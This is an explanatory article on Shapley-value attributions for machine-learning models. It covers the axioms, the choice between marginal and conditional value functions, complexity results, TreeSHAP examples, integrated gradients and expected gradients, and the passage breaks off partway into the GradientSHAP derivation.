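# GradientSHAP and other approximations to Shapley-value attributions for models with many features

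## Shapley values as explanations of a prediction

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the participants who produced it together. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players form groups and every group earns some amount. Machine-learning researchers use the same rule to explain predictions. The players are the inputs to a model, the total is the model's output on one case, and an input's Shapley value is its share of the credit for that output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the best-known framework of this kind. The number of model evaluations needed to compute Shapley values exactly doubles with each added input, so people use approximations for images, text and wide tables. GradientSHAP is an approximation that uses the gradients of a neural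 network.

An attribution of this sort is *local*: it explains the output $f(x)$ of a model $f$ on a single input $x$, not the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. It assigns one number to each of the $d$ features, where a feature is anything in the input that can receive credit (a table column, a pixel, a token, or a group of these). For a linear model with output $\beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_dx_d$, the product $\beta_ix_i$ is an obvious candidate for feature $i$'s share. However, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, this product measures the feature's effect relative to $x_i = 0$, and zero may have no special meaning for that feature. A deep network or a large ensemble of decision trees has no single coefficient per feature, so the shares need another definition.

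### The formula and its axioms

A *coalition* $S$ is a set of features treated as present while the rest are treated as absent. A *value function* $v$ assigns to each coalition the model's output $v(S)$ when only the features in $S$ are present. The *marginal contribution* of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ that does not contain it is $v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)$, the change in output when $i$ is added.

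A feature makes a marginal contribution to each of the $2^{d-1}$ coalitions of the other features, and these contributions generally differ. The Shapley value is a weighted average of them. With $N$ for the set of all features,

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The weights make more sense in terms of orderings. Let the features arrive one at a time in random order, with all $d!$ orders equally likely, and credit each feature with the change in $v$ at the moment it arrives. Feature $i$'s average credit is

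$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Counting shows that the two formulas agree. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ sequences and the features after $i$ in $(d-|S|-1)!$ sequences, so exactly $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!$ of the orders put $S$, and nothing else, ahead of $i$.

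In a user study, Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide a patient's sickness score between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 5 for a patient with exactly one symptom, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. The patient in question has both, so the score to divide is 2. If fever arrives first, it raises the score from 0 to 5, and cough then lowers it to 2, a contribution of −3. In the opposite order, cough contributes 5 and fever −3. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two values add up to 2. Another 52 people answered a similar question about sharing a prize. The most common answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods tested. This is fairly weak evidence, since both were toy problems with two or three players.

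The stronger case for the formula is axiomatic. Shapley proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions for every value function:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. In work on attribution the usual name is *completeness*.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get equal shares.
- Null player, or dummy: a feature whose marginal contribution is always zero gets zero.
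- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the proof, which breaks a value function into simple games. For each nonempty coalition $T$, one game has value 1 if all members of $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. There are $2^d - 1$ such games, and every value function with $v(\emptyset)=0$ is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The axioms fix the shares in each game, because features outside $T$ are null players and get 0, while the members of $T$ are interchangeable and split the 1 equally. By linearity, a feature's share in the full value function is the weighted sum of its shares in these games. For example, the sickness score is 5 times the fever game, plus 5 times the cough game, minus 8 times the game for both together, so fever's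 share is 5 − 8/2 = 1, as before.

### Lundberg and Lee's framework

By 2017 there were several methods for explaining single predictions, and it was often unclear how they related to one another. Lundberg and Lee noticed that six of them produce explanations of the same form, which they called an additive explanation model:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z'_i .$$

Here $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The explanation is thus a linear model with inputs $z'_i$, and its coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attributions.

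LIME, one of the six, fits such a linear model to the outputs of $f$ on altered copies of the input, using weighted regression with heuristically chosen weights. DeepLIFT passes contributions backwards through a neural network and measures them against a reference input, so that they sum to the difference between the network's outputs on the actual and reference inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with all reference activations set to zero. The other three methods come directly from game theory. Shapley regression values require training a new model for every subset of features. Shapley sampling values avoid this retraining by filling in absent features from the training data, and they sample terms of the Shapley sum. Quantitative Input Influence, a broader framework for auditing algorithms, includes a nearly identical sampling scheme.

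Lundberg and Lee then set three requirements for the coefficients of an additive explanation. *Local accuracy*, which is the same as completeness, requires $g$ to return $f(x)$ when every feature is present. *Missingness* requires that a feature absent from the original input get no credit. *Consistency* requires that if a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one model as in another, its attribution is at least as large too. Their theorem states that only one additive explanation model satisfies all three, and that its coefficients are the Shapley values. An additive method that yields other coefficients must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency, as LIME does with its heuristic weights. Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP, a regression whose weights recover Shapley values, and Deep SHAP, an adaptation of DeepLIFT, as replacements.

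Lundberg and Lee's theorem holds only if symmetry is added as an explicit requirement. The theorem builds on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young, who assumed symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee claimed that this assumption was redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) gives a counterexample. The model is $f = x_1x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature is independently 1 with some tiny probability and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are about a third each. A rule that always adds the features in the order 1, 2, 3 and credits each with its marginal contribution gives feature 3 almost all the credit. This rule is plainly unfair, yet it satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency.

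### What it means for a feature to be absent

In the sickness example, absence had an obvious meaning because a patient can have no cough. Most features have no such state. A mortality model needs a number for age, for example, and everyone has an age. Because a model accepts only complete inputs, it doesn't define a game until we choose how to fill in the absent features. We write $x_S$ for the input's values on a coalition $S$, and $\bar S$ for the features outside it. Most of the literature uses one of three value functions.

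*Baseline Shapley values* take the absent features from one reference input $b$, the baseline:

$$v_b(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S}).$$

This requires only one model evaluation per coalition, but the attributions depend heavily on $b$. The 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues illustrates this with a linear model of height, weight and gender and a baseline of all zeros. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the dataset codes male as 0, but −10 under an equivalent model if it codes male as 1. Similarly, in images, a pixel that matches the baseline can never receive credit. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) explained an image classifier against an all-zero baseline, and dark regions came out as unimportant. This bias disappeared when 1,000 randomly chosen baselines were used instead.

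*Marginal Shapley values* average over a background distribution $D$ of reference inputs, in practice often a sample of training rows:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{B\sim D}\bigl[f(x_S,\, B_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Each draw takes all the absent values from the same row, which preserves correlations among the absent features but not their correlations with the present features. This is because the row is chosen independently of $x_S$.

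*Conditional Shapley values* keep that link. They average the output over cases that share the present values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

If a person's weight is present and their height is absent, conditional values use heights from people of that weight. Marginal and conditional values agree when the features are independent, but generally differ otherwise.

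Marginal values have a convenient relation to baseline values: they are their average over the background distribution. The marginal value function is by construction the average of the functions $v_b$, and the Shapley formula is linear in $v$, so the average can move outside:

$$\phi_i(v_{\text{marg}}) = \phi_i\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{B}[v_B]\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_{B}\bigl[\phi_i(v_B)\bigr].$$

Chen and colleagues proved in 2019 that marginal Shapley values are the average of the Shapley values computed against each background input separately. They did this to correct the first version of Deep SHAP, which used the average input as its only reference. Averaging the inputs first can give different values. For example, suppose $f = x_1x_2$ is evaluated at (1, 1), with a background that is half (0, 0) and half (1, 1). Each feature gets 1/2 against (0, 0) and 0 against (1, 1), so its marginal value is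 1/4. Each feature gets 3/8 against the average input (1/2, 1/2).

The background also determines what the explanation compares the case with, so the same prediction can have different Shapley values that are all correct. In the same 2019 paper, a network predicts high mortality for a 67-year-old man. His age and sex account for most of the prediction when the background is the general population, but they no longer matter when it is limited to men over 60, and the man may have no particular cause for concern.

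Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation, so in the strict 2017 sense SHAP values are conditional Shapley values. Conditional expectations are hard to compute, however, and the paper reaches something workable in two steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]\;\approx\; f(x_S,\, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]).$$

The first step assumes that the features are independent and replaces the conditional value function with the marginal one. The second assumes that the model is linear and replaces the marginal value function with a baseline value function that uses the average input as its baseline. If both assumptions hold, the three value functions agree and the Shapley value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$. If either fails, an algorithm that relies on it converges to a different quantity, and drawing more samples does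 not remove the difference.

The uniqueness theorem guarantees one attribution for each value function, but it does not determine which value function to use. Different value functions can give different attributions, each satisfying every axiom with respect to its own $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless as a defence of any particular method. They point out that the axioms constrain $v$ rather than $f$, the function users care about, and that a feature $f$ ignores need not be a null player in $v$. They therefore stated axioms about $f$ directly, including one under which switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the attributions unchanged. They proved that baseline Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy these axioms for a given baseline, but the theorem does not determine which baseline to use.

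### Marginal against conditional values

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued for marginal values using a model of two binary features, $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$. The features are always equal in the data, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/2. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the two attributions must sum to 1/2. Under the conditional value function, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ implies that $x_1 = 1$, so whichever feature is added first gets the whole 1/2. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 1/4, although the model doesn't use $x_2$. Under the marginal value function, adding $x_2$ never changes the value, so $x_2$ gets 0.

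The argument for the marginal expectation is causal in a narrow sense: a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the real-world quantities they represent. To find out what an input does, we set it to a value and leave the other inputs as they were. The expected output after this intervention is the marginal expectation. On this view, the quantity Lundberg and Lee treated as an approximation to the conditional expectation is the correct one, and using better conditional estimates makes SHAP worse.

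Conditional values are also hard to estimate in practice. Sundararajan and Najmi computed them from the training rows that match the present values exactly, but with continuous features hardly any rows match. Once a single feature is present, the only matching row may be the case being explained. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and averaged over orderings, every feature gets the same share. They found that adding a tiny amount of noise to a diabetes dataset with ten features produced this result. Averaging over similar rows instead of identical ones helps, but the attributions then depend on the definition of "similar". These problems come from the estimator rather than the conditional value itself, but any alternative estimator also has to model the distribution somehow, and its errors are hard to check because the true conditional expectations are unknown outside synthetic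 data.

The best-known test case for the dispute is in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* by Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020). They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The model doesn't use body mass index, so the marginal value of body mass index is zero. But when they included it among the features to be explained, its conditional values were substantial and the shares of the other features shrank. Conditional attributions therefore depend on which variables the analyst lists, including variables the model has no access to.

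Defenders of conditional values see this as a merit. If a lender dropped a protected characteristic from its model but the remaining features carried much of the same information, conditional values would reveal the dependence, while the characteristic's marginal value would be zero. (Chen and colleagues concede that a simple correlation analysis can also find such proxies.) Defenders also argue that marginal values mix the present features of one person with the absent features of another, so the model may have to run on a combination that no real person has, such as a very low weight with a very high body mass index. The model's output for such an input may be arbitrary because training did not constrain it, but the marginal value still includes it in the average.

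Another of their examples shows how credit moves between correlated features. It uses $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features of mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal values are 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$, the formula gives them conditional values of $2+\rho/2$ and $3-\rho/2$, so at perfect correlation they share the credit equally. That will mislead someone who wants to know what the code computes, but someone who wants to know which measurements carry information about the outcome may prefer it, since fitting divides the coefficients between two nearly identical features partly by chance.

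Chen and colleagues drew that conclusion and supported it with two experiments. In the first, they took a loan model and set up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear score the marginal value $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean, equals the drop from setting feature $i$ to its mean. The second experiment is more informative. They simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and fitted a sparse regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and discard the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 true genes. But marginal values did about as well with a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and fitting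 that regression took seconds, compared with six hours to estimate the conditional quantities.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes replacing observation with intervention in the real world, rather than inside the program, using a causal graph of the features. If two features are correlated only through a common cause, the causal values equal the marginal ones, because changing one feature would not change the other. If each feature influences the other, the causal values equal the conditional ones. The method is hard to apply because in most applications nobody knows the causal graph.

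None of these choices is wrong in itself, but *Null importance* (2026) notes that the meaning of an attribution of zero depends entirely on the value function. A marginal Shapley value of zero for body mass index is consistent with a model that does not use it, but does not show whether the model's other inputs encode it.

Usage has mostly shifted to the marginal value function. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes it as dominant in recent papers and in the most common software, and notes that Lundberg himself later adopted it for its causal interpretation. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for tree ensembles, also default to it, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*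 (2026) still describes the conditional version as the standard one, citing Lundberg and Lee.

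## Why exact Shapley values become impractical as features are added

The Shapley value can be computed directly from its definition by evaluating $v$ on every coalition, taking the differences and averaging them. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ coalitions. A baseline value function needs one model evaluation per coalition, while a marginal value function with $m$ background inputs needs $m$ per coalition, or $m \cdot 2^d$ in total. These evaluations are enough to compute all $d$ attributions, since they all use differences between the same $2^d$ values of $v$. Explaining only one feature takes just as many evaluations, because its $2^{d-1}$ marginal contributions already involve every coalition.

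For a model that runs 10,000 evaluations a second, with a single baseline, the times are:

| Features | Coalitions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 seconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 30 hours |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 3.5 years |
| 60 | about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 3.7 million years |

Using a background of 1,000 inputs increases the 30 hours to 3.4 years. Faster hardware helps little, since a thousandfold speed-up allows only about ten more features in the same time. Exact computation is infeasible for images. A 28 by 28 picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and, with one feature per pixel, about $10^{236}$ coalitions. A 224 by 224 image, a common input size for image classifiers, has about $10^{15{,}104}$. Merging pixels into groups reduces the count, but the attributions are then for groups rather than individual pixels.

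### Hardness results

These counts describe one method, but any method that can only run the model and observe its outputs must also evaluate every coalition to be exact for every model. Each $v(S)$ has a nonzero weight in the Shapley formula, so a different value at a single unevaluated coalition would change the answer. Algorithms that can read the model's weights or splits have more information, but the hardness proofs cover them too.

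An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as $d^2$ or $d^3$. For some problems, such as finding values that make a logical formula true, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would let us solve all such problems in polynomial time, and *#P-hard* if it would let us count all their solutions in polynomial time, which seems to be harder still. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard or #P-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

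Hardness results for Shapley values are older than the use of Shapley values in machine learning. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1994 paper by Deng and Papadimitriou among the works that established #P-hardness in various settings. For machine-learning models, the difficulty of computing exact Shapley values depends on both the model and the value function.

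Even baseline Shapley values, the simplest kind, can be hard to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for ensembles of decision trees that classify by majority vote. The proof starts from a logical formula made of $m$ short clauses, all of which must be true. For each clause, it builds a small tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and an extra feature $e$ equals 1. It then adds $m-1$ trees that always vote 0. A majority of the $2m-1$ votes is $m$, so the ensemble outputs 1 exactly when $e = 1$ and every clause is true.

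When we explain the all-ones input against an all-zeros baseline, each coalition of the other features sets some variables to true and the rest to false. The marginal contribution of $e$ to that coalition is 1 if these values satisfy the formula and 0 if they don't. The Shapley value of $e$ is therefore positive exactly when the formula has a solution, which is NP-hard to decide. Marzouk and colleagues use a similar argument for neural networks with sigmoid units, which they build to imitate a weighted vote. The hard problem in that vote is deciding whether a given voter can ever change the outcome.

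Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that computing the Shapley values and computing the model's average output are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, when the features are independent. Marginal and conditional values agree in this case. The average output is no harder to compute than the Shapley values because, by completeness, the attributions sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, and subtracting that sum from $f(x)$ gives the average output.

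The other direction is more surprising, because it recovers a sum over exponentially many coalitions from a modest number of averages. The Shapley weights depend only on coalition size. Let $V_k^+$ be the sum of $v(S\cup\{i\})$ over all coalitions $S$ of $k$ other features, and let $V_k^-$ be the corresponding sum of $v(S)$. Then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\frac{k!\,(d-1-k)!}{d!}\,\bigl(V_k^+-V_k^-\bigr),$$

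so we need only $2d$ numbers. To find the $V_k^+$, keep feature $i$ present and make every other feature present independently with probability $q$. The expected value is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}q^k(1-q)^{d-1-k}\,V_k^+ .$$

It is also the model's average output under a modified distribution, in which every other feature takes its value from $x$ with probability $q$ and a random value otherwise. The features are still independent under this distribution. Computing the average for $d$ different values of $q$ gives $d$ linear equations, which determine the $d$ unknowns. Repeating this with feature $i$ absent gives the $V_k^-$.

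The average output of some models is easy to compute. For a linear regression, it is the output at the average input. For a decision tree, we add up each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it, and for a sum of trees, we do this for each tree and add the results. But Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that the average output of a logistic regression is hard to compute, even if every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

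Their proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Suppose the list is 1, 2 and 3, and three binary features determine which numbers are selected. With very large weights and a suitable constant, the logistic regression outputs almost exactly 1 if the selected numbers add up to more than 3, half the total, and almost exactly 0 otherwise. Three of the eight selections add up to more than 3, so the average output is about 3/8. By symmetry, another three add up to less than 3, so the remaining two (3 alone, and 1 with 2) add up to exactly 3. The number of equal splits can therefore be calculated from the average output, and counting these splits is #P-hard for long lists. The result also applies to neural networks with sigmoid units, because a single such unit is a logistic regression.

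Conditional Shapley values can be hard to compute even for a trivial model. Suppose $f(x) = x_1$ and the data distribution is a table of training rows. The marginal value of feature 1 is $x_1$ minus its mean, and the marginal values of all other features are zero. One pass over the table gives the average output, but Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing the conditional values is #P-hard in general for such models. Each coalition selects a different subset of matching rows, with no simple pattern to exploit across subsets.

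The table combines results from Van den Broeck and colleagues and from Marzouk and colleagues. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists under standard assumptions.

| Model | Baseline, or marginal over data rows | Marginal, independent features | Conditional over data rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, sum of trees | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Majority vote of trees | Hard | Hard | Hard |
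| Network with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even when a feature's marginal contribution is the same for every coalition. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves #P-hardness for neural additive models, which apply a separate network $f_i$ to each feature and add up the results. Each feature's marginal contribution in these models is always $f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$. But a network with one numerical input can encode a logical formula, so its average over all possible inputs may be hard to compute. Averaging over a finite background sample avoids this problem.

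Arenas and colleagues showed that even approximating Shapley values can be hard. They studied logical formulas that are true when every condition in at least one of several lists holds, with independent features. Under widely believed assumptions, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a small *relative* error in the Shapley value for these formulas, and no polynomial-time algorithm can always determine which of two features has the larger value. Sampling can still keep the *absolute* error small with high probability when the model's output is bounded. However, an absolute error of 0.01 is fine for a value of 0.3 but makes the estimate useless if the true value is 0.000001, and the order of two nearly equal features may remain unknown.

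These worst-case results show that no fast algorithm handles every model in a class, but a particular model may still be easy. The logistic regression in the proof has enormous weights chosen to encode an arithmetic puzzle. If the weights are instead whole numbers between −100 and 100 and the features are binary and independent, there are at most $200d+1$ possible scores. We can compute the probability of each score by adding the features one at a time, then use these probabilities to find the average output and the Shapley values in polynomial time. The hardness results also describe how computation grows with $d$, so exact values can still be practical when there are few features. A network with 12 features needs only 4,096 evaluations per baseline, however complicated it is. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Verified SHAP* that #P-hardness is a worst-case result,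 and their algorithm computes guaranteed bounds on the exact values for neural networks.

### Linear models and the maximum

Exact Shapley values are easy to compute for a linear model under the marginal value function. Adding feature $i$ changes the output by $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, its coefficient times its distance from the mean, whichever features are already present, so no averaging over coalitions is needed. This method, Linear SHAP, takes time proportional to $d$. For conditional values of correlated features, Chen and colleagues describe a version that assumes a multivariate normal distribution. It uses matrices defined by sums over exponentially many coalitions, but these don't depend on the input, so the method estimates them once by sampling and each later explanation is fast.

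Linear SHAP also applies to the log odds of a logistic regression, which are a linear function of the features. The hardness result above concerns the predicted probability, so the choice of output to explain can determine whether exact computation is feasible.

The maximum function is nonlinear, but it depends only on the largest value present. In the second user study by Lundberg and Lee, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and won $5, the highest of their scores. Each man's share is the average amount he adds to the maximum if they arrive in random order. The man with 4 raises the maximum only if he arrives before the man with 5, which happens half the time, so his share is 4/2 = 2. The man with 5 always raises it, from 0 or from 4 with equal probability, so his share is (5 + 1)/2 = 3, and the third man gets nothing. Max SHAP extends this calculation to $d$ inputs by sorting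 them and finding the probability that each one raises the maximum above each of the others. There are about $d^2$ such pairs, so the running time is $O(d^2)$ instead of $O(d\,2^d)$.

Researchers have found exact algorithms for several other kinds of model. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists Gaussian processes, graph neural networks, and nearest-neighbour methods that assign credit to training examples. But the best-known algorithms are for trees.

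### TreeSHAP on a small tree

TreeSHAP has two versions that use different value functions. A small example shows the difference. Van den Broeck and colleagues use a dataset with two binary features and six rows: (0, 0) twice, (0, 1) once, (1, 0) once and (1, 1) twice. Suppose a tree first tests $x_1$ and returns 0 if $x_1 = 0$. Otherwise it tests $x_2$ and returns 12 if $x_2 = 1$ and 0 if $x_2 = 0$, so the tree computes $12x_1x_2$. Its output at (1, 1) is 12 and its average over the six rows is 4, so the two features' attributions at (1, 1) must sum to 8.

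*Interventional TreeSHAP* computes baseline Shapley values for each background row and averages them to get exact marginal values. For each row, it goes down the tree and compares the input with the baseline at every split. If both would take the same branch, the feature makes no difference there. If they would take different branches, the input's branch requires the feature to be present and the baseline's branch requires it to be absent. The path to a leaf therefore determines which features must be present and which must be absent to reach it.

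Suppose a leaf has value $c$ and requires $p$ features to be present and $a$ to be absent. In a random order of arrival, one of the $p$ features earns $c$ if it comes after the other $p-1$ and before all $a$. One of the $a$ features loses $c$ if it comes after all $p$ and before the other $a-1$. The shares are therefore

$$c\,\frac{(p-1)!\,a!}{(p+a)!}\quad\text{and}\quad -c\,\frac{p!\,(a-1)!}{(p+a)!}.$$

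In the example, only the leaf with value 12 contributes. Against the baseline (0, 0), reaching this leaf requires both features, so each gets 12/2 = 6. Against (0, 1), the input and the baseline agree on $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets all 12. Against (1, 0), $x_2$ gets all 12, and against (1, 1) both get 0. The average for $x_1$ over the six rows is (6 + 6 + 12 + 0 + 0 + 0)/6 = 4, and $x_2$ also gets 4. According to Chen and colleagues, the running time is linear in the size of the tree and in the number of baselines.

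*Path-dependent TreeSHAP* uses counts, stored in the tree, of how many training rows reached each node, instead of using background rows directly. To evaluate a coalition, it starts at the root and follows the input's branch at each split on a present feature. At a split on an absent feature, it takes both branches and weights them by their shares of the training rows. For the coalition containing only $x_1$, it reaches the second split, where two of the three training rows have $x_2 = 1$, and gets 12 × 2/3 = 8. For the coalition containing only $x_2$, it weights the two branches at the root equally, because each received three training rows, and gets 0/2 + 12/2 = 6.

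| | Marginal | Conditional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $x_1$ only | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| $x_2$ only | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Both features | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The path-dependent value function equals the conditional one for $x_1$ alone and the marginal one for $x_2$ alone. The row counts at the second split reflect the value of $x_1$ because the tree has already tested it, but the counts at the root cannot reflect the value of $x_2$. So $x_1$ gets more credit than $x_2$, even though the two features are interchangeable in both the model and the data. A tree that computed the same function but tested $x_2$ first would reverse the attributions.

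Lundberg and his co-authors originally presented this algorithm as an exact way to compute conditional values. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed with their six-row example that it is not exact. Their hardness result also implies that no correction could make it exact while keeping its running time polynomial, unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues accordingly classify it as an estimator of conditional values with bias but no variance. It returns the same answer on every run, and that answer is generally wrong for the conditional value function.

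TreeSHAP avoids the exponential time needed to evaluate every coalition separately by processing coalitions together and keeping totals by coalition size as it moves down the tree. This takes $O(LH^2)$ time for a tree with $L$ leaves and depth $H$, regardless of the number of training rows. For 1,000 trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves each, $LH^2$ summed over all the trees is about 2.3 million, whether the dataset has 30 features or 3,000.

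Both versions explain each tree in an ensemble separately and add up the results. Linearity allows this if the ensemble's output is a sum or average of its trees' outputs. A majority vote is neither, so vote-based classifiers are hard in the table above, while regression ensembles are not.

### What neural networks lack

TreeSHAP is fast because a tree's output splits into small games, one for each leaf. Each game involves only the features tested on the path to that leaf, at most $H$ of them, and each split tests only one feature. A typical hidden unit in a fully connected network instead takes a weighted sum of all its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The effect of one feature on the unit can therefore depend on all the others, and the next layer combines the units in the same way.

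Networks with ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their weighted input, are piecewise linear, so within one piece the network is a linear model. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and their boundaries usually depend on many features at once. Switching features between baseline and input values can move the input from one piece to another, so the formula for a single piece does not give the Shapley value. Boetius and colleagues report that earlier exact methods for neural networks had to enumerate all coalitions.

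Unlike an ordinary decision tree, a network has an output with a gradient with respect to the input. A single backward pass computes the slope for all $d$ input values and takes about as much compute as a few model evaluations.

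## How GradientSHAP works

A gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to each input value at one point. The simplest way to turn slopes into attributions is to multiply each one by the difference between the input and a baseline, which gives feature $i$ $(x_i-b_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. For a linear model, this equals the baseline Shapley value, $\beta_i(x_i-b_i)$, because the slope is the same everywhere. In a neural network, the slope at the input can be very different from the slope elsewhere, so the product can be badly wrong. GradientSHAP instead draws baselines from a background distribution, takes the gradient at a random point between the input and each baseline, multiplies it by the input minus that baseline, and averages the results.

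### Saturation and integrated gradients

The best-known problem with plain gradients is *saturation*. A network's output often rises as a feature increases and then levels off. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) illustrates this with a function of one feature, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. Suppose the input is 2 and the baseline is 0. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the only feature should get an attribution of 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so its gradient attribution is zero. The same problem occurs in a classifier whose predicted probability is close to 1, since the probability can hardly rise any further.

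Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed a solution in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Their method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. A point on this line is $b+\alpha(x-b)$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x,b)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

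In the saturated example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1.

Integrated gradients always satisfy completeness if $f$ is differentiable along the line. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr).$$

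Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $f(x)-f(b)$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal. ReLU networks have kinks where the slope is undefined, but the equality still holds if the line crosses them only at isolated points, because the output doesn't jump there.

The formula also gives zero attribution to any feature that the model ignores, because the model's slope with respect to that feature is zero everywhere. Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, even if they are built differently, because the only information the formula uses about a network is the function's gradient.

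In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points on the line. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* that the original integrated gradients paper recommends 20 to 300 gradient calculations for each input.

### Averaging over baselines

Integrated gradients, like baseline Shapley values, depend heavily on the choice of baseline, as *FRInGe* (2026) notes. Neither method gives credit to a feature whose value matches the baseline. For example, Erion and colleagues found that integrated gradients with a black baseline leave out the black parts of objects in photographs.

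Their solution, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over baselines $B$ drawn from a background distribution $D$:

$$\text{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{B\sim D}\bigl[\text{IG}_i(x,B)\bigr].$$

This looks expensive, since it contains an integral along a line for every baseline in the background. However, the integral over $\alpha$ is itself an average over a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An average of averages can be written as one average over both random quantities:

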